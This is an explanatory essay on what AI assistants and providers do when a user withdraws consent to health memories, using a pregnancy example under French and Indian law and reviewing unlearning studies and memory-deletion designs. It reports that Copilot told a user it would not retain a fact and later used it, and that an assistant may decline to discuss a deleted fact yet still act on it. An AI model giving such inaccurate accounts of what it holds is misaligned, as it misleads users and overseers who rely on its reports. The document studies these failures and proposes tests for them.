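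Information that a model seems to have forgotten may only be hidden. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues compressed models after unlearning by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained 21 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83 per cent after it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that the retraining had not included. The models regained 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

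*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) offers a more durable method. The researchers first suppressed the unwanted knowledge, then damaged the model's weights with random noise and retrained it to imitate the suppressed version. The result resisted relearning about as well as a model that had never seen the data, and took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation of full retraining. That much computation might be worthwhile for removing dangerous knowledge once, but it is far too much for removing a single fact about one user, such as a pregnancy.

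For individual users, replacing the model is the more realistic remedy. Providers release new models frequently, and if they leave a user's chats out of the next training set and retire the old model, her data eventually goes out of use. This works only if the new model isn't trained on the old one's answers, which could contain traces of her data. It is also slow, so a provider that expects withdrawals would do better to wait some weeks before training on a chat, so that the chats of users who change their minds quickly are never used in training.

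### A note from 20 May, withdrawn on 1 June

Suppose the woman agrees to health memories on 20 May 2027, a week after India's main rules take effect, and the assistant saves "The user is pregnant" the same day. On 25 May it uses the note to plan a menu. On 1 June she withdraws her consent to health memories and to training, but keeps her account and her old chats. Her provider makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 35 days. The table shows what should happen if she lives in France or in Pune.

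| Where the pregnancy is recorded | France | Pune |
|---|---|---|
| Saved note | Stop using it and erase it without undue delay after 1 June | Stop using it within a reasonable time and erase it, but archive a copy until at least 20 May 2028 |
| Profile and the note about cheese | Erase or rebuild without the pregnancy | The same, with an archived copy |
| Search index | Erase the embedding and complete the clean-up | The same, with any archived copy out of the assistant's reach |
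| Chat and menu of 25 May | May stay in her history if she agreed to that, but not in recall | The same |
| Last backup with the note, from 31 May | Overwritten on 5 July | Overwritten on 5 July, while the archive remains |
| Service log | Technical entries may stay for security, without the note's text | At least a year from each entry |
| Hosting firm | Erases on the provider's instruction | Erases, but may have to hold the archived copy |
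| Training set | Remove the chat before the next training run | Remove it from training, with an archived copy |
| Model trained on 28 May | Depends on whether anyone could extract the fact | No guidance yet |

In the French case, if the user also sends a formal erasure request on 1 June, the provider must normally tell her by 1 July what it has done, but may take until 1 September if the request is complicated. The provider shouldn't treat these deadlines for answering her as permission to use the note in the meantime.

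The end date for the Indian archive is less certain, because the one-year period could start when the assistant saved the note, last used it or erased it. The copy should therefore be deleted on 20 May, 25 May or 1 June 2028 respectively. DSCI's *FAQs on Data Retention and Data Erasure*, from an Indian industry body for data protection, lists erasure on withdrawal and the one-year minimum a few lines apart but doesn't explain how a company should do both. The practical answer is to move the copy to separate storage that neither the assistant nor the people who train models can open.

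She could check some of this by asking the provider in July 2027 what it still holds about her. In France, a complete answer should no longer include the note, but in Pune it should include the archived copy because the company still stores it.

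## How should an assistant behave after consent is withdrawn?

When a user withdraws consent for the assistant to remember a fact, the assistant should stop using it, pause any task that depends on it, and tell the user truthfully what the provider still holds. The law determines what the provider must erase but leaves most of the assistant's conduct to the product's designers.

### In the middle of a conversation

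Suppose the woman with the meal plan is halfway through a chat about next week's dinners when she writes, "Actually, don't remember that I'm pregnant." The fact is still in the context, so the model processes it again with every new message. The assistant could keep using it until the chat ends, stop using it immediately, or ask her what she wants.

She asked the assistant to stop remembering her pregnancy, but she still needs a menu that is safe for her. The assistant should probably finish the menu with the pregnancy in mind and carry nothing over to later chats. This fits European law, because planning this week's dinners is a different purpose from remembering her pregnancy next month. If she writes "stop using that" instead, the assistant should leave the pregnancy out of the menu too. When her wording is unclear, it can ask, "Should I still take it into account for this menu?"

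Removing a fact in the middle of a chat is technically fairly simple, because the program can leave the user's message out of the next prompt. Telling the model to ignore the fact is much less reliable. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* describes a user who asked ChatGPT to forget something, but the information came up again in the next exchange.

The program also has to leave out some of the assistant's own replies, because they can pass on what the user said earlier. In another example from the same paper, the model sees only the last five messages of a chat. When it writes the eighth message, it can no longer see the first, in which the user gave a location. The eighth still reveals the location, because the model can see the fourth message, which it wrote with the first in view. A reply that began "Since you're expecting, here's a safer menu" would pass on the user's pregnancy in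 the same way.

If a user asks about cheese after the assistant has dropped the fact that she is pregnant, the assistant can answer as it would answer anyone. It can mention that pregnant women should avoid soft cheese made from raw milk, because this general warning uses no data about her.

### While an agent is working

Suppose she has asked an agent to order the week's groceries. The agent has filled half the basket, leaving out certain cheeses, when she withdraws her consent to health memories.

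If the agent keeps using her health data, she gets a safe basket, but in France the provider would have no legal ground for using it, since a contract is not enough for special-category data. It would be worse for the agent to forget the data and keep filling the basket without warning her, because it might then add swordfish, and she would not know that it had chosen the remaining items by different rules.

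The agent should stop before the next step that it can't undo, such as paying. It should report what it has ordered and what it has told other companies, then ask how to proceed. The user might tell it to finish this order as planned, which is a new consent limited to one task. She could also list foods to leave out without saying why.

If the agent has already paid, the supermarket can deliver the goods without knowing why the user chose them. India's Act leads to the same result, since the online shop in its example must still deliver what a customer has paid for. An agent that tells the supermarket "no raw-milk cheese" without saying why will have less to retract later, although even that instruction hints at the reason.

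*Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a memory design called MaRS. When memory is full, the system may not discard a fact that an active task depends on unless an equivalent summary replaces it. This rule is sensible for saving space, but it would be wrong to apply it when a user withdraws consent, because the summary would preserve what the user wanted deleted. A product built on this design would need to let withdrawals override the rule.

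### "Forget my pregnancy"

When a user asks an assistant to forget a pregnancy, the system has to work out which stored items to remove. A search for the word "pregnant" finds notes containing that word but misses "avoid raw-milk cheese and swordfish until March". A search by meaning would probably find "expecting a baby" but might still miss the note about food.

The paper *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* shows how information can remain available after a user deletes it. In one chat, the user deletes the two messages that say he lives in Paris, but a reader can still infer this from two later replies. The same thing happened in Gemini, which lets users delete individual prompts. In Copilot, a user removed a fact from the saved memories and was told that Copilot would not retain it, but Copilot later referred to it because it was still in the chat history. OpenAI warns users that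 removing information may require deleting every chat in which they shared or referred to it.

Deletion by origin is more dependable, because it follows the records of how each item came about. It works as follows.

1. Whenever a model writes a note, a profile or a reply, the system records every item that was in the model's prompt. These are the new item's sources. A message that the user typed has none.
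2. When the user asks the assistant to forget something, the system searches for the items that state it and shows them to her for confirmation. Call this set *S*.
3. The system adds every item that has a source in the set, then every item that has a source among those, until it finds no more. The result, *D*(*S*), is the smallest set that contains *S* and every item with at least one source in *D*(*S*).
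4. It immediately stops the assistant from reading anything in *D*(*S*), before the slower clean-up begins.
5. It deletes each item, or rebuilds it from sources outside *D*(*S*).
6. It sets a block, so that the process that reads old chats doesn't learn the fact again.

The table shows what happens to the woman's data when she withdraws her consent on 1 June. She wants to keep her old chats for the recipes in them.

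| Item | Sources | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Message of 20 May: she is pregnant and her brother is in debt | None | Keeps it in her history but out of recall |
| 2. Note: "The user is pregnant" | 1 | Deletes it |
| 3. Note: "Avoid raw-milk cheese and swordfish until March" | 2 | Deletes it |
| 4. Note: "Money is tight" | 1 | Deletes it, or rebuilds it from the remark about the debt |
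| 5. Message of 22 May: she dislikes mushrooms | None | Keeps it |
| 6. Note: "The user dislikes mushrooms" | 5 | Keeps it |
| 7. Profile: "Expecting a baby, on a budget, no mushrooms" | 2, 4, 6 | Rebuilds it from item 6 as "No mushrooms" |
| 8. Menu of 25 May | 3, 6, 7 | Keeps it in her history but out of recall |

The system deletes each item's embedding along with the item. It removes the note about cheese without having to detect that the note implies a pregnancy. But it also removes "Money is tight", because the user mentioned the pregnancy and the debt in the same message. To keep that note, the provider would have to show a model only the half of the message about the debt. Losing the note would matter little, since it was probably wrong.

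When a user asks an assistant to forget something, the system also needs to keep the request and the assistant's reply out of recall, because both can state the fact. Otherwise, a background process could extract the pregnancy from "Forget my pregnancy" or from a reply such as "I've forgotten that you're pregnant".

Agents may also have turned a fact into something that doesn't look like a memory. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) includes cached outputs and learned skills among the things that can outlast a deleted source. If an agent has developed a shopping routine that skips raw-milk cheese, it should keep a record of that routine's sources too.

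Deletion by origin can miss a fact that the user stated in two separate messages. If she asked about morning sickness in a separate chat on 28 May, that message has no link to the one of 20 May, so only the search in step 2 can find it. The method would probably fail most often in cases like this.

### The price of deleting thoroughly

The rule in step 1 treats everything in the prompt as a source, whether or not the model used it. This is safe but can delete many stored items. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives a simple approximation. If a model wrote an item from *f* messages and the user asks the assistant to forget a random share *p* of her messages, the item survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*f*. When *p* is 1 per cent, an item written from 4 messages has a 96 per cent chance of surviving, and one written from 100 has a 37 per cent chance.

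In one set of measurements, forgetting 1 per cent of the messages erased 73.0 per cent of the derived memories when a model summarised whole sessions with earlier summaries in view, but only 3.8 per cent when it wrote notes from four messages at a time. The assistant also gave better answers with the short notes. The provider can restore much of what is lost by having the model summarise the remaining messages again. Still, a provider that expects users to withdraw consent has good reason to prefer short notes to a running profile, and short notes are also easier to justify under the GDPR.

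A system could record only the sources that seem to have mattered, such as the three most similar to the new note. That would spare more notes, but Ameur and colleagues point out that it guarantees nothing, because a model can copy a detail from a source the system didn't record.

The LinEra system uses encryption to make deleted data unreadable, even in copies that nobody has located. Each message has its own key, and the key to a derived note depends on the keys of all its sources. Once the system destroys a message's key, nobody can compute the keys of the notes that came from it, so those notes become unreadable even in old backups. Its developers planted secrets in conversations, deleted them, and gave a simulated attacker every stored file and all current keys. The attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had an independent key, and none with LinEra.

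Ordinary deletion can create a new copy. Researchers found that deleting a memory in mem0, an open-source memory program, wrote its old text into a history table. By contrast, a provider using LinEra in India would destroy data that it must keep for one year unless it first encrypted the archive copy under a separate key.

### Three designs that limit what the assistant holds

MaRS comes closest to deletion by origin. It links each summary to the items it came from, and an erasure request removes an item and everything that depends on it. The system then rebuilds the affected summaries or marks them as less well supported. Users can also keep information about a particular person out of long-term storage, which would suit the brother's case.

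The MaRS design is worth borrowing, but the evidence for it is thin. Alqithami ran 300 simulations to compare six rules for discarding memories when space runs out. Privacy scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.78, with no significant difference between the rules. Failing to honour a deletion lowers the score, but so do other violations, so the score can't show whether deletion worked. The agents completed only 6 to 8 per cent of their goals, weighted by difficulty. The abstract and the results table also disagree. In the abstract, the most elaborate rule has the best overall score, 0.911. In the table, it has the lowest score of the five rules listed, 0.589, and random deletion ranks first.

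Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrivacy*, try to keep private details off the provider's servers. A small model on the user's phone finds these details in each message and replaces them with labels such as EMAIL_1 before it is sent. The phone stores the real values and puts them back into the reply. Across three memory systems, this lowered answer accuracy by 0.71 to 1.60 percentage points, while blanking out the details lowered it by up to 41.87 points. The best detection model scored 86 per cent on the team's own benchmark, on a measure that combines missed details and false alarms, so some details would still reach the provider.

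Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested detection and usefulness but not withdrawal of consent. In principle their design would help, because a user could erase the list on her phone that shows what each label stands for, without trusting the provider. But the words around a label can reveal its meaning. For example, "No swordfish until March because of HEALTH_1" could suggest that the user is pregnant.

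SP-Mem, the third design, keeps two versions of each private fact. The assistant can search the vague version freely, but it must ask the user before opening the separate store that holds the exact value. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested the design with 100 invented users and 5,400 questions. When the user refused permission, exact values still appeared in 1.1 to 1.2 per cent of answers. The assistant never asked for permission needlessly, but it failed to ask in 8 to 16 per cent of the cases where it should have.

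SP-Mem used 26 to 31 per cent as much text as supplying the whole history, slightly more than rival memory systems used. It completed tasks at least as well as supplying the whole history did in 45 to 71 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, so it is sometimes less useful.

None of these tests covers withdrawal of consent. The closest case is a user refusing permission for one answer, after which SP-Mem uses the vague version instead. But a vague version such as "has a condition that affects her diet" is still health data, and a user who has withdrawn her consent is entitled to have both versions erased.

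### "What do you still know about me?"

If a user deletes her health memories and then asks what health data is still held about her, "nothing" is probably the wrong answer. The assistant's memory may no longer contain any, but the provider's logs and safety scores can remain after a memory is deleted.

To read the logs out to her, the assistant would need access to them, which would put information about the pregnancy back into the prompt. Reading logs out to users would also let a fraudster find out which messages had triggered a warning. The assistant should instead describe what it can see and say that other records exist: "I have no saved memories about your health. Your old chats are still in your history. The company also keeps security records that I can't open, and you can request a copy here."

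The program should take the first part of that answer from the database. In tests by Jarin and colleagues, assistants left out much of the data they held when asked a general question about it.

The GDPR doesn't require access requests to take a particular form, so her question may count as one even though she typed it into a chat. The provider should at least direct her to the right page. The copy she receives should include personal data in the logs, with exceptions such as information whose disclosure would harm other people's rights. In India, she might not be able to get records that the provider keeps to detect offences.

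MaRS also issues "privacy receipts", which list what the system has stored, summarised or removed. They are a good idea, but a receipt that reads "Removed: pregnancy" is a new record of the pregnancy if the provider keeps it. To avoid this problem, MaRS stores a hash, a short code computed from the text, in its internal log instead of the text. This is weak protection for a predictable sentence, because anyone can compute the hash of "The user is pregnant" and look for a match. The provider should give the full receipt to the user and keep only the item numbers.

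### When forgetting could do harm

Suppose the assistant has also saved "The user is allergic to peanuts". The user withdraws consent to all health memories, and a month later she asks for a noodle recipe.

In France, the provider can't keep the note for her own good without her consent. There is a good argument against keeping it even where the law might allow it. If the assistant kept whatever it judged important, users could withdraw consent only when the provider agreed with them.

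Deleting the allergy note without comment is lawful but careless, since she may have been thinking only of the pregnancy. The assistant should tell her once that the allergy is among the notes it will delete, and offer to keep that one. If she accepts, that counts as new consent to keep the note. If she declines, the assistant should not ask again, because repeated warnings would pressure her to change her mind.

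After a user withdraws consent to health memory, the assistant can ask "Any allergies?" before it suggests a recipe. Asking doesn't rely on memory, so it also protects users who never agreed to health notes. Some users will find the question tiresome, but they can turn health memory back on.

Suicide risk is harder to handle, because an assistant can't sensibly ask every user about it before every answer. Suppose a user talks about suicide in April and deletes his health memories in May. He may still be in danger, and he may have deleted them because he feels worse. If he later asks about his medication, the question might look harmless to an assistant that no longer has the April conversation.

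But a hidden note would deceive him about what he had deleted. The note could also be out of date, and the assistant might for months treat every sad remark as an emergency.

In the EU, a provider that relied on a user's explicit consent to keep a note must erase it when the user withdraws consent, unless a national law lets the provider keep it. A provider that still uses context for safety when memory is off, as OpenAI does in rare cases, should say so next to the memory switch, so that users don't assume that turning memory off stops this use.

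On balance, the assistant should forget the user's April conversation and respond to signs of danger in the current one, although it will sometimes miss a person at risk as a result. If he withdraws his consent during a crisis, the assistant should keep using what he said in that chat to support him and direct him to a crisis service. Questions about which notes to keep can wait. The assistant could also help him write a safety plan that he keeps himself or shares with someone he trusts.

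### A test for functional deletion

After functional deletion, the assistant can no longer retrieve the information, and the information no longer affects its answers or actions. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* uses a similar standard, under which a deleted message may remain in storage as long as the model never receives it again. Functional deletion is less than full legal erasure, because a copy may survive in a backup. But a provider can meet this standard in Pune as well as in France, since India's archived copy can be kept where the assistant has no access to it.

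A regulator could test for this by extending the method of Jarin and colleagues. It would open pairs of accounts and hold the same conversations in both, but give the facts under test to only one account in each pair. It should state some facts directly, only imply others, and include the rest in pasted text. The regulator would wait for the assistant to build its profiles, check that the assistant could retrieve the facts, and then withdraw consent using the ordinary settings.

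The regulator would question the assistant through both accounts after 48 hours and again after 31 days, when providers' usual 30-day periods have ended. The second round would also show whether a background process had extracted the facts again from old chats. If the provider trains on chats, the regulator should repeat the questions when the next model comes out.

An assistant can refuse to discuss a fact and still act on it, so the regulator should not only ask questions but also set tasks whose results the fact would change, such as planning a menu or drafting an email to a colleague. Suppose, using invented figures, that it tests 300 pairs of accounts, and the assistant leaves soft cheese out of 45 menus for the accounts that once mentioned a pregnancy and out of 15 menus for the others. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 15,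 so chance is an unlikely explanation.

If none of the 300 accounts reveals a deleted fact, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of disclosure is below about 1 per cent, which a test with two personas couldn't show. With no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence level is roughly 3/*n*.

The main obstacle is effort. Jarin and colleagues spent about 400 hours collecting data from five assistants, partly because the products have barriers to automated use. A regulator could require the provider to supply test accounts without those barriers.

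European authorities can also demand access to a company's data and equipment, so inspectors could run a second test from the inside. They would search the databases, indexes and backups for the planted facts, much as the simulated attacker did in the study by Ameur and colleagues. In France, they should find nothing except copies the provider can justify, such as a recent backup. In India, they should find the facts in the archive but nowhere the assistant can read.
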